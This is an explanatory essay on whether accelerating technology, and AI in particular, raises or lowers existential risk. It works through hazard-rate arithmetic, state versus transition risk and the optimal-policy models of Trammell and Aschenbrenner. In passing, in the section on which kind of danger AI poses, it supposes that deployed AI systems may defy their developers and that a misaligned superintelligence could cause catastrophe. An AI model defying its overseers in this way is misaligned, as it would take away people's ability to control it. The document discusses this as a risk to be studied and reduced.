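# Does faster AI development reduce existential risk when governments behave realistically?

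## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Writers usually name nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI as possible causes. All of these come from technology, so many of the same writers conclude that a society that wants to survive should develop it more slowly. A few economists have argued nearly the opposite, using models in which faster progress can make the next few years more dangerous but still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

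Two effects produce this result. If the world is passing through a dangerous stage of development, its chance of surviving depends on how many years that stage lasts, and faster progress shortens it. Faster progress also makes people richer sooner, and richer people will give up more consumption to avoid dying. A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which announced an early version of the argument, compared the problem to choosing whether to walk or run a fixed distance in the rain, where a runner is hit by more drops each second but reaches shelter sooner.

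Under the second effect, wealth may make a society willing to pay for safety, but a government still has to turn that willingness into rules, inspections and research. The most optimistic results come from models in which a government does this perfectly. Governments facing advanced AI may instead act late, weakly, or in ways that add to the danger. Whether speeding up AI is prudent or reckless could therefore depend on which kind of government one assumes.

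### From yearly danger to the chance of survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of survival is e^(-X), where e is about 2.718. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a year for ten years, then X = 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, the probability of survival is e^(-0.10), or about 0.905, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. This is slightly less than 10 percent because each year's risk applies only if civilization has survived until then.

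X is close to the chance of catastrophe when the risk is small, but the two diverge as the risk grows. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies the same arithmetic to frontier AI by the month. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, while a 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative risk, X, of about 1.39. X can exceed one because it is not a probability.

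It can also be infinite. A hazard rate that stays at 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a century and more than 99 percent within five. Given enough time, catastrophe is certain. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out, a long future is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero, and falls fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the rate were 1 percent a year for a decade, half that for the next decade, and so on, X would be 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 and onward. That sum never passes 0.20, which leaves humanity an 82 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. (They count only catastrophes of human making, and cite an estimate that puts the natural hazard below one in 870,000 per year.)

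With these definitions, we can work through the puzzle by adding up the hazard rate over the years. Suppose a world must pass through two levels of technology before it reaches a third that is perfectly safe. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year at the first level and 1 percent a year at the second. The world spends twenty years at each of these levels on the slow path and ten years at each on the fast path.

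| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate in years 11 to 20 | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
| Chance of catastrophe within 20 years | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Chance that a catastrophe ever happens | 19.7% | 10.4% |

The speed-up cuts the danger over the whole history nearly in half, even though it multiplies the danger in the first twenty years by five.

In the invented world, faster development reduces total risk because danger accrues for every year spent at a level of technology and the final level is safe. If each new technology instead carried a fixed amount of danger whenever it arrived, doubling the speed would only bring the same total danger sooner.

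The choice of time horizon also matters, and it drew an early complaint. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post noted that his graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI mostly look 20 to 100 years ahead. Over the first hundred years, the commenter said, the accelerated path looked more dangerous. Another commenter replied that if AI determines the outcome within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth never arrive. A model can therefore be right about total risk over the long run and still mislead about a technology whose decisive period comes early.

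### Three meanings of "faster"

Acceleration means moving faster along a given path of technology, so that each level is reached sooner. To see what it does to X, it helps to add up the danger level by level instead of year by year. At each level A, the contribution to cumulative risk is the hazard rate there, δ(A), multiplied by the time spent there, and that time is the inverse of the speed of progress, Ȧ. In symbols:

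X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this formula to separate several changes that ordinary speech lumps together as "faster progress".

A one-off jump raises the level of technology for a while, after which the world returns to its old schedule. For example, an invention might arrive five years early and be followed by a lull until everything else catches up. The jump can raise or lower X, depending on whether the temporarily higher level of technology is more or less dangerous than the level the world would otherwise have had.

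In a temporary acceleration, progress speeds up over some range of technology levels and then resumes its normal pace from the higher point, so every later level arrives earlier. The extreme case is a permanent jump to a higher level, which is equivalent to skipping ahead in time and removes the risk from the skipped period. As long as the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, this cannot raise X. If X was finite, it falls. If X was infinite, it stays infinite, because catastrophe was already certain.

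A permanent acceleration can do more, because it can make an infinite cumulative hazard finite. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows linearly, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, and its total over all time is infinite, so the world has no chance of lasting forever. Doubling the speed does not help, because it only halves the hazard rate and the total is still infinite. But if technology grows with the square of time, the hazard rate falls like 1/t², so the total is finite and the world has some chance of lasting forever.

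By the same reasoning, permanent stagnation at any level with some danger makes catastrophe inevitable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. A pause is much milder than permanent stagnation. Halting all technology for one year at a hazard rate of 1 percent adds 0.01 to X and has no other effect on survival, provided that nobody uses the year to make anything safer.

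That proviso matters a great deal for AI. The results above concern what Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as a perfectly balanced acceleration, which speeds up every determinant of the hazard rate together. They say their argument does not cover speeding up some technologies but not others. Their example is that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. Most AI proposals would speed up or slow down AI itself, while vaccines, diplomacy, legislation and much else continue at their own pace. In Gan's model, which covers only AI, slowing down adds months of exposure but also gives safety research more time to work, so whether it raises or lowers risk depends on how productive that research is.

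### The planner and the discount rate

Economists often study policy by imagining a planner, a single decision-maker who sets policy for the whole society. The planner adds up people's well-being over the years in which humanity survives, giving later years less weight. The discount rate determines how much less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 2 percent a year in their simulation, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that rate, a benefit a century away counts for about 14 percent of the same benefit today, and one five centuries away for about one part in 22,000. Higher rates give stranger results. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives the example of a 5 percent rate applied to lives, which makes one person alive now worth more than 8 billion people living 500 years from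 now.

In these models, an optimal policy gives up consumption for safety until the last unit given up is worth as much as the safety gained, using the planner's own discount rate. "Optimal" means consistent with the planner's preferences, not morally good, so a planner who barely cares about the year 2500 can still follow an optimal policy.

Such a planner still has a reason to protect the long-run future, because an existential catastrophe would also kill the people the planner does care about. As people grow richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives, while the life they stand to lose is worth more to them. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, they shift spending toward safety for their own sake, which also benefits distant generations. The first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) made the decision-maker impatient and selfish,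 with no concern for population growth, and found that the relative value of life still rises with wealth whatever the discount rate. Patience does affect how soon serious spending on safety begins and how large it is.

This has some support outside the growth models. Leigh's lecture reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Even with no weight on future generations, some versions justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year, and the baseline version justifies more than 8 percent. So a government's short-sightedness is not, by itself, a serious problem for the argument.

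The planner's other qualities are much harder to find in a real government. The planner knows the hazard rate and what it would cost to lower it, acts without delay, and has no rivals. Soon after the 2019 post appeared, one reader worried more about competing nation-states than about underinvestment in safety. Another pointed to criticism by the researcher Carl Shulman, who holds that fear of falling behind an adversary can drive dangerous spending no matter how high consumption is.

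### One title, several papers

"Existential Risk and Growth" has been the title of several rather different papers, and people who cite it do not always mean the same claim.

Aschenbrenner wrote his preliminary draft, dated 2 September 2019, as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, where the economist Philip Trammell supervised him. In the draft's model, society decides how to divide scientists and workers between consumption and safety. Faster growth during the dangerous period raises risk at first but improves the odds of survival in the long run. In a gloomier case, where danger grows quickly enough with the size of the economy and research yields diminish rapidly, catastrophe may be impossible to avert. Aschenbrenner's working paper, *Existential risk and growth* (2020), kept the main claim, and a popular essay, *The Risks of Stagnation*,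 brought it to a wider audience.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's joint 2024 version is nearly a new paper. Technology now grows on its own, and the planner chooses only how much consumption to sacrifice for safety. They derive the conditions for an existential risk Kuznets curve, a path on which the hazard rate first rises with development and later falls. They also analyze the danger that comes from the act of developing technology, which is new in this version. They conclude that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration contributes to the danger directly.

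The claim changed again in the 23 December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) now conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes cumulative risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, but beyond it, more consumption comes with more risk.

This claim is more careful than "faster is safer" and easy to misread. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the authors' statement that the best rate stays positive as long as existing technology poses any danger, and concludes that risk "is outrun". But a positive best rate shows only that stopping isn't best, not whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast.

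Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge how much their conclusion depends on government policy. In conference slides from January 2025, they qualify their main claim with the words "if optimally regulated" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). In their 2024 paper, they deny that they are arguing against regulation, since a main reason growth lowers risk in their model is that it makes regulation become severe sooner. They also concede that if policy is not optimal, the benefit of acceleration "may be reduced or even overturned", and they call for more research on how policy toward risky technologies goes wrong.

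They argue that slower progress lowers cumulative risk through this channel only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching safety sooner. Yet in their example, safety measures improve forever, and policy fails only in that the improvements follow a fixed schedule regardless of how fast technology advances. A permanent acceleration is then enough to reduce the probability of survival from above zero to zero.

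## Whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk accrues for every year spent at a given level of technology. A nuclear arsenal, for example, can destroy a civilization in any year that it exists, even if nobody is inventing new weapons. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from developing something new. A virology experiment that might release a new pathogen is dangerous mainly while someone is running it. Faster progress affects the two risks differently, which is easiest to see if we first leave governments out.

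### How speed affects state risk

The formula for adding up danger level by level comes from a change of variable in the 2024 paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Under pure state risk, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, so cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

In a short stretch of time dt, technology rises by its speed multiplied by that time. So dA = Ȧ dt, which means that dt = dA/Ȧ. Substituting this turns a sum over years into a sum over levels of technology:

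X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

The second version counts each technology level once, so it works only if technology passes through every level without falling back or getting stuck. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology always rises, and without limit.

Speeding up changes only the denominator. A stretch of development with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year contributes 0.05 to X if it takes ten years, and 0.025 if it takes five. Later stretches don't become more dangerous, because the hazard rate at each level is the same whenever the world gets there. Any acceleration therefore lowers a finite X, but a temporary one leaves an infinite X infinite because it removes only a finite amount.

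A year of development at m times the normal speed lowers X by (m - 1) times the current hazard rate. For example, at a hazard rate of 1 percent, a year at double speed lowers X by 0.01, because the world completes two years' worth of development in one.

If technology stagnates permanently, catastrophe is eventually certain even at a very low hazard rate, because the risk accumulates. At a rate of one in ten thousand a year, the chance of surviving the next thousand years is 90 percent, but the chance of surviving the next fifty thousand is less than 1 percent. Catastrophe is also certain if technology keeps improving toward a ceiling, unless technology at that ceiling is perfectly safe.

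Even if catastrophe is certain, speed can affect when it comes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the hazard rate never falls to zero, acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy. A world that stagnates at a hazard rate of one in ten thousand a year lasts ten thousand years on average. If it accelerates into a permanent rate of one in a thousand, it lasts closer to one thousand years. Neither world has any chance of lasting forever, but it would be odd to be indifferent between them.

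So the case for speed depends on the hazard rate eventually falling, and a model that contains only technology gives no reason to expect this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that anyone who thinks technology has made the world more dangerous so far would be accelerating on a "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who objects that writers mostly assert, without defending it, that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous stage it will one day leave behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the idea by arguing that richer societies buy more safety, which requires adding policy back to the model.

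### How speed affects transition risk

For transition risk, the hazard rate depends on how fast technology is advancing as well as on its level. Keeping safety policy fixed, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as

δ = c · A^α · Ȧ^ζ

where c is a constant, α reflects how much more dangerous later technologies are than earlier ones, and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) reflects how strongly danger responds to speed. Dividing by speed, as before, gives

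X = ∫ c · A^α · Ȧ^(ζ-1) dA

If the world moves m times as fast at every level, X is therefore multiplied by m^(ζ-1).

When ζ is 0, the risk is pure state risk, and speed has no effect on the hazard rate. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total doubles. The table applies this to an invented path on which X is 0.10 at the original speed.

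| Chance that a catastrophe ever happens (illustration) | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0 (pure state risk) | 18.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| ζ = 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| ζ = 2 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

ζ depends on whether several risky developments are more dangerous together than one after another. If two laboratories run unrelated experiments, each with the same chance of disaster, the total risk is the same whether they run them in the same year or ten years apart, and ζ is 1. If the second laboratory would have learned from a near miss at the first, running both at once is more dangerous, and ζ is above 1. ζ could also be below 1, for instance if two inventions each guard against the other and the most dangerous time is the gap between their arrivals.

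The middle case, in which the danger comes from developing new technologies, is the best known. Trammell and Aschenbrenner identify it with the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016. Each proportional advance carries the same chance of catastrophe, however soon it follows the last. They also mention Bostrom's 2019 comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might destroy the civilization that draws them. If the fiftieth ball is one of these, drawing faster only means reaching it sooner.

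When technology grows at a steady percentage rate, its level and its absolute speed rise together, so under the formula a rising hazard rate could come from either. The history of nuclear weapons and biotechnology therefore does not show that rapid progress is dangerous in itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that if proportional growth has been roughly constant, anyone who thinks the hazard rate has risen must think that each proportional advance has become more dangerous. That could be true at any value of ζ.

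With safety policy fixed, then, acceleration lowers transition risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. (A government that responds optimally can push this threshold higher.)

### Why halting differs from slowing

If all the danger is transition risk, complete stagnation is the safest path, because a world that develops nothing new faces no such danger. Slowing down without stopping may not make the world any safer. Suppose ζ is 0.5, and take the same path with X = 0.10. Cutting the speed to one hundredth makes each year a tenth as dangerous, but the world takes a hundred times as long to pass through the same levels. X therefore rises to 1.0, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 63 percent.

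This jump occurs because a slow world still eventually reaches every level, while a halted world never goes beyond the level where it stopped. In the formula, slowing down changes the speed inside the integral, whereas halting cuts the integral short. Over a fixed period such as a century, the slow world would also look safe, but only because most of its dangerous inventions would come after that period.

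The same distinction appears in Jones's work. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, his models contain a level of technology at which it is best to stop, but the speed of development before that level does not affect cumulative risk. Someone who accepts the Russian roulette picture could consistently support a permanent ban on some technology while seeing no safety benefit in approaching it more slowly.

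The more dangerous existing technology is, the sooner a permanent halt stops being attractive. Suppose ten dangerous inventions lie ahead, each adding 0.01 to X, and the world stops after three, avoiding 0.07 of cumulative risk. If existing technology carries a state risk of 0.01 percent a year, that risk adds up to the same amount in 700 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it takes only 70 years. A temporary halt delays the seven remaining inventions but doesn't prevent them, so it helps only if they become safer in the meantime.

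### The speed with the least total risk

Most real dangers come partly from having a technology and partly from developing it. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that a growing literature on technology and existential risk studies settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. They ask instead which rate of growth minimizes cumulative risk when some danger is already present.

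According to a passage that 2PM reproduces from the paper, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each additional simultaneous experiment adds more danger than the one before. The growth rate that minimizes total risk can then be finite, though it is still positive if there is any state risk.

A simplified version shows why. Let S be the total state risk along a path at its present speed, and let T be the total transition risk. If the world moves m times as fast at every level, cumulative risk becomes

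X = S/m + T · m^(ζ-1)

As m approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, so crawling along is never best if S is above zero. If ζ is above 1, the second term grows without limit as m rises, so unlimited speed is not best either. The minimum lies between them, at

m = [S / ((ζ-1) · T)]^(1/ζ)

For example, suppose that ζ is 2, S is 0.08 and T is 0.02. The best speed is then twice the present one, which lowers X from 0.10 to 0.08. If S is instead 0.02 and T is 0.08, so that most of the danger is transition risk, the best speed is half the present one, and X again falls to 0.08. Doubling the present speed in this second case would raise X from 0.10 to 0.17 and the chance of catastrophe from 9.5 to 15.6 percent.

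The risk-minimizing speed is positive in both worlds, but only the first should speed up. 2PM claims that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", which is hard to square with this arithmetic. Slowing down slightly lowers X whenever (ζ - 1) × T is greater than S. If ζ is 2, this requires only that transition risk be larger than state risk. If ζ is 1 or less, slowing down never helps, however large the transition risk is. (A permanent halt still might, for the reasons above.)

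So we need to know how much of a technology's danger comes from having it and how much from developing it, and how strongly the risk from developing it (the transition risk) depends on the speed of development.

### Which kind of danger AI poses

Advanced AI seems dangerous both to have and to develop. In Gan's framework, state hazard comes from AI systems already in use, which have more opportunities to defy their developers the longer they run. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

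Gan assumes that step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, which amounts to setting ζ to 1. Slowing down then leaves the step hazard unchanged, so it can lower the total hazard only through the extra safety research it allows. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

The value of 1 is a modelling choice, also made in Jones's 2024 model of AI risk, and is not based on measurement in either model. The true value may be higher, because competition could lead developers to train the next model before they understand the last one. They would then lose the chance to learn from its failures, like the two laboratories that run their experiments at once.

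McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats AI almost purely as a transition risk. He focuses on superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He expects cumulative risk to jump when someone first creates one and probably to stop rising after that. By then, either an existential catastrophe will have happened, or humanity will have an aligned superintelligence (one that pursues the goals people intended) powerful enough to prevent other catastrophes.

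This picture assumes that the first superintelligence permanently settles the outcome, but McAleese also describes a case in which it might not. If computer hardware became so cheap that anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer, the danger would continue every year as a state risk, potentially a very high one. He counts this as a possible drawback of delay, since hardware may keep improving while the leading developers wait, allowing more groups to afford to build dangerous systems. Whether AI is mainly a state risk or a transition risk may therefore depend partly on when it arrives.

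### Reaching AI before other dangerous technologies

One of Bostrom's arguments for reaching superintelligence early concerns the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced biotechnology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, then superintelligence, humanity has to survive all three transitions unaided. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could help control the other two, so humanity would face only one transition unaided. Unlike the state-risk argument, this one supports speeding up AI relative to other technologies, and it would hold even if the danger of each technology did not depend on speed.

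McAleese uses estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 10 percent from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He puts two groups of other human-made dangers at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. The dangers other than AI total about 8 percent.

If humanity faces all of these and AI comes last, the total risk is about 17 percent. If AI comes first and an aligned superintelligence removes the other risks, the total is 10 percent, so facing AI first lowers the risk by about 7 percentage points. The reduction is smaller if AI is more dangerous, because the other risks disappear only if AI goes well. Gan's scenario uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization. If AI were that dangerous, facing it first would lower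 the total risk by only 2 points.

The argument also depends on AI reducing the other dangers soon enough. A system short of superintelligence might help people design pathogens well before any system could reliably stop them. If so, rushing AI would also bring forward some of the biological danger.

McAleese leans toward delay. He guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. But waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers for longer. McAleese adds up Ord's figures for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and gets a state risk of 0.003 percent a year, about 300 times smaller than the reduction from a year of alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks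 humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

Other estimates of the existing danger are higher, but not by enough to reverse this comparison. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, following a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, set the present hazard rate in their simulation at about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, McAleese's year of research would still remove ten times as much risk as existing dangers pose during that year.

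*Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, explains that he does not welcome faster progress in computer hardware, in large part because he judges the state risk of the period before AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. The notes raise a counterargument based on the Great Filter, the hypothesis that some obstacle stops nearly all life from developing into a civilization visible across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, waiting could be more dangerous than the historical record suggests.

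The risk from other new technologies is harder to compare with the risk from AI. McAleese accepts that it may be as large, and that accelerating AI might be right if the risk from other technologies is larger or growing. But he concludes that another year of delay "might still be beneficial", because AI is probably the highest step risk.

That reason is weaker than it looks. In the urn model, a very dangerous ball is just as dangerous if it is drawn a year later. The case for delay depends on McAleese's estimate that research lowers AI risk by one percentage point a year. Spread evenly over a century, the 8 percent risk from other technologies comes to 0.08 points a year, so delay would reduce total risk even if alignment research were a tenth as productive as he estimates. But new technologies arrive unevenly, and if a delay of a few years let self-replicating nanotechnology come before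 AI, risk could rise by several points at once.

McAleese's one point a year is a rough estimate, equivalent to assuming that the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve, and he calls both figures very uncertain. He also expects returns to diminish eventually, so he would not delay AI for centuries. He would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies along with AI, which would allow more alignment research without giving them a head start, though he acknowledges that this coordination may be difficult. Without that coordination, his figures imply that rushing to develop AI first reduces overall risk only if it sacrifices less than about seven years of alignment research.

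## How risk behaves when governments respond optimally

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how safety spending could make the hazard rate fall even if every new technology makes the world more dangerous. In their 2024 model, a planner chooses at every moment how much of the available technology people may use.

### The planner's choice

Let A be the most that people could consume with existing technology, and let x be the fraction of it that the planner allows, between 0 and 1. Actual consumption is then

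C = A · x

If x is 1, people sacrifice nothing for safety. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth of what they could have had, perhaps because the planner bans a dangerous production process or diverts money to a service such as pandemic detection. Technology grows at a constant rate g, whatever the planner decides.

The hazard rate depends on both technology and the planner's choice:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

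The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard rate, and the exponent α describes how strongly technology raises it. If α is 1, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate as long as x stays the same. The exponent β describes how strongly giving up consumption lowers the hazard rate. If β is 2, giving up 10 percent of possible consumption lowers it by 19 percent, and giving up 20 percent lowers it by 36 percent.

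Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes (α > 0). They also assume that each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before (β > 1).

They also assume that β is greater than α, so a society can use technological progress to become safer without becoming poorer. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles. If the planner halves x, consumption stays the same. Doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, but halving x divides it by four, so it ends up at half its old level. If β were no greater than α, the hazard rate would not fall even if people put every gain from progress into safety. Only a collapse in consumption could then prevent catastrophe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as another way of destroying civilization.

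The planner also needs a measure of how much people value consumption:

u(C) = (C^(1-γ) - 1) / (1-γ)

The curvature γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of C. Utility is 0 when C is 1, the level at which life is only just worth living. If γ is 1.5, utility is 1 when C is 4, 1.5 when C is 16 and 1.8 when C is 100, and it never reaches 2. The planner adds up expected utility over all future years, discounted at a rate ρ.

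In the December 2024 simulation, ρ and g are both 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take ρ, g and γ from central estimates in macroeconomics. They choose α, β and δ̄ to give a hazard rate of about 0.1 percent today and a readable graph. The simulated history starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year represents the present. At that point, a year of life is worth about four times a person's annual consumption. The worked examples below use these values.

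### Why the hazard rate rises and then falls

Suppose the planner is considering whether to let people consume 1 percent more. Their gain in utility is proportional to C^(1-γ). The hazard rate rises by about β percent, and the extra danger threatens v, the expected discounted value of civilization's whole future. The planner therefore compares C^(1-γ) with β · δ · v. If the gain is larger even when x is 1, the planner gives up nothing. Otherwise, the planner lowers x until the two are equal:

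C^(1-γ) = β · δ · v

In the simulation's present, giving up 1 percent of consumption would lower welfare by a little more than twice as much as the added safety would raise it, so the planner keeps x at 1. Over the next 25 years, technology grows by about 65 percent, and the hazard rate grows with it. The welfare loss from giving up 1 percent of consumption also falls by about 22 percent, and the future becomes slightly more valuable. By then the loss equals the gain from added safety, and the planner starts to give up consumption. The hazard rate peaks at just under 0.2 percent a year.

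From there, x declines, eventually by about 1.2 percent a year. Consumption still grows by about 0.8 percent a year because technology improves faster than x declines, and the hazard rate falls by about 0.4 percent a year. A century after the peak, the planner is giving up about 70 percent of possible consumption, but people still consume about twice as much as they did at the peak.

This rise and fall is the existential risk Kuznets curve. It is named after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises with income and then falls. The hazard function closely resembles one that the economist Nancy Stokey used for environmental damage in 1998. The rising value of life relative to consumption drives the curve. If consumption quadruples from its present level, the value of a year of life rises from four years' consumption to about ten.

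The sudden start of safety policy is unrealistic, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it a potentially unappealing feature. It happens because even the first small sacrifice provides only limited safety. If the first precautions were far more effective than later ones, the planner would adopt them early, while the hazard rate was still rising, but the long-run path would be the same.

If the simulation's present hazard rate were about 0.25 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, and its other numbers stayed the same, the planner would already be giving up consumption for safety. The simulation is therefore not advice to spend nothing on safety today. Charles Jones's baseline calculation, in which society should spend more than 8 percent of GDP on AI risk, implies that society should already be making such sacrifices.

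### Why survival requires γ above 1

Once the planner is making sacrifices, the rule above can be rearranged to give the hazard rate that the planner accepts:

δ = C^(1-γ) / (β · v)

As people grow richer, the hazard rate that governments accept depends on whether the benefit of consuming 1 percent more grows as fast as the value of the future.

| Curvature | Benefit of 1% more consumption | Value of the future | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of lasting survival |
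|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ below 1 | Keeps rising | Rises equally fast | Levels off above zero | None |
| γ = 1 | Stays the same | Rises in proportion to time | Falls like 1/t | None |
| γ above 1 | Falls toward zero | Approaches a ceiling | Falls by a steady percentage | Positive |

If γ is below 1, a richer society has more to lose, but it also gains more from each percentage increase in consumption. The planner therefore never wants the hazard rate to fall below a certain positive level, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. If γ is 1, the hazard rate approaches zero, but too slowly for cumulative risk, X, to stay finite. X stays finite only if γ is above 1.

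If γ is 1 or less, the optimal policy for a government that maximizes discounted well-being therefore makes human extinction certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on values above 1 partly because several economic studies support them. But those studies describe people at today's incomes, while the survival result requires the same curvature to hold as consumption grows without limit. If future technology keeps producing things people badly want, such as many more years of healthy life, extra wealth could lose its value more slowly than the model assumes.

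Growth must also be fast enough. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, rather than by a steady percentage, the planner's sacrifices would still push the hazard rate toward zero, but perhaps too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. With the simulation's numbers, survival would require k to be above 5. If k were 4, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually, even if the government responded optimally throughout.

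### How optimal policy strengthens the case for speed

Without policy, acceleration lowers X because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A planner adds to this benefit by making the later levels, reached when the world is richer, safer than the earlier ones. Faster growth then brings forward the time when people are willing to pay for very strict precautions.

The planner also responds to expected growth. If people expect to be much richer in 30 years, extinction today would destroy a more valuable future, so stricter safety policy is worthwhile now. Once mitigation has begun, a 10 percent rise in the value of the future, v, lowers the hazard rate the planner accepts by about 7 percent in the simulation. This effect is limited because v cannot exceed 1/(ρ(γ-1)), which is 100 in the simulation's units, and it is already about 70. Expected growth also has no effect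 on policy at technology levels where the planner would still give up no consumption for safety.

Greater wealth and greater patience both lead the planner to set stricter safety policy. A proportional rise in A and a proportional fall in ρ have comparable effects.

A temporary boom lowers risk less reliably than a lasting acceleration. Suppose technology rises 10 percent above its normal path for a few years and then returns to it. A boom before the planner has started to act raises the hazard rate by 10 percent while it lasts. A later boom lowers the hazard rate by about 2 percent, because the planner's response more than offsets the danger from the extra technology. A lasting acceleration lowers X whenever it occurs, provided that all the danger is state risk and γ is above 1.

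### The size of the effect in the simulation

On the simulated path, the probability of survival from the present onward is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then advance technology by ten years at once, raising A by about 22 percent. X falls by about 0.011, the danger those ten years would have contributed, and the probability of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

This gain comes entirely from skipping ten years of risk. The planner would have given up no consumption during those years, so the leap doesn't change policy at the levels it skips. The gain is also modest for a decade of progress in every field at once. If McAleese is right that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by about one percentage point, losing one year of that research to the leap would cancel the gain.

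A lasting change in growth matters much more. The time spent at each technology level is inversely proportional to g, so permanently doubling growth to 4 percent would at least halve X and raise the probability of survival from 65 percent to at least 80 percent. Permanently halving growth to 1 percent would at least double X and reduce the probability of survival to 42 percent or less.

Most of the risk also comes after the hazard rate peaks. A 65 percent probability of survival corresponds to an X of about 0.43, and only about 0.03 of that comes from the 25 years before the peak. The remainder is so large because the hazard rate takes about 170 years to halve. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends more on whether governments keep tightening safety policy for several centuries than on what they do in the next few decades.

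These figures come from the December 2024 version of the paper and are best read as illustrating its mechanism. In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep the Kuznets curve but add technological solutions as another way progress can reduce danger. An invention that removes a hazard at little cost helps even if nobody becomes more willing to pay for safety. Gan, citing a 2026 version, credits the paper with distinguishing risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. This distinction matters for AI because a planner's response can also change how speed affects transition risk.

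### Optimal policy and transition risk

With policy held fixed, acceleration raises transition risk whenever ζ, the exponent on the speed of progress in the hazard rate, is above 1. A planner who is already making sacrifices responds to faster progress by making larger ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration then lowers X as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ-1)

With the simulation's values of β and γ, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 5. For example, in the earlier case where ζ is 2 and the speed of progress doubles, the hazard rate would quadruple if x stayed the same. But the planner lowers x, which limits the increase to about 32 percent. Since the world passes through those technology levels in half the time, their total contribution to X falls by about a third instead of doubling.

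To offset the extra danger, the planner must cut consumption by about 43 percent for as long as the acceleration lasts. A real government that sped up AI research would have to impose a cut this large while new products were making people richer.

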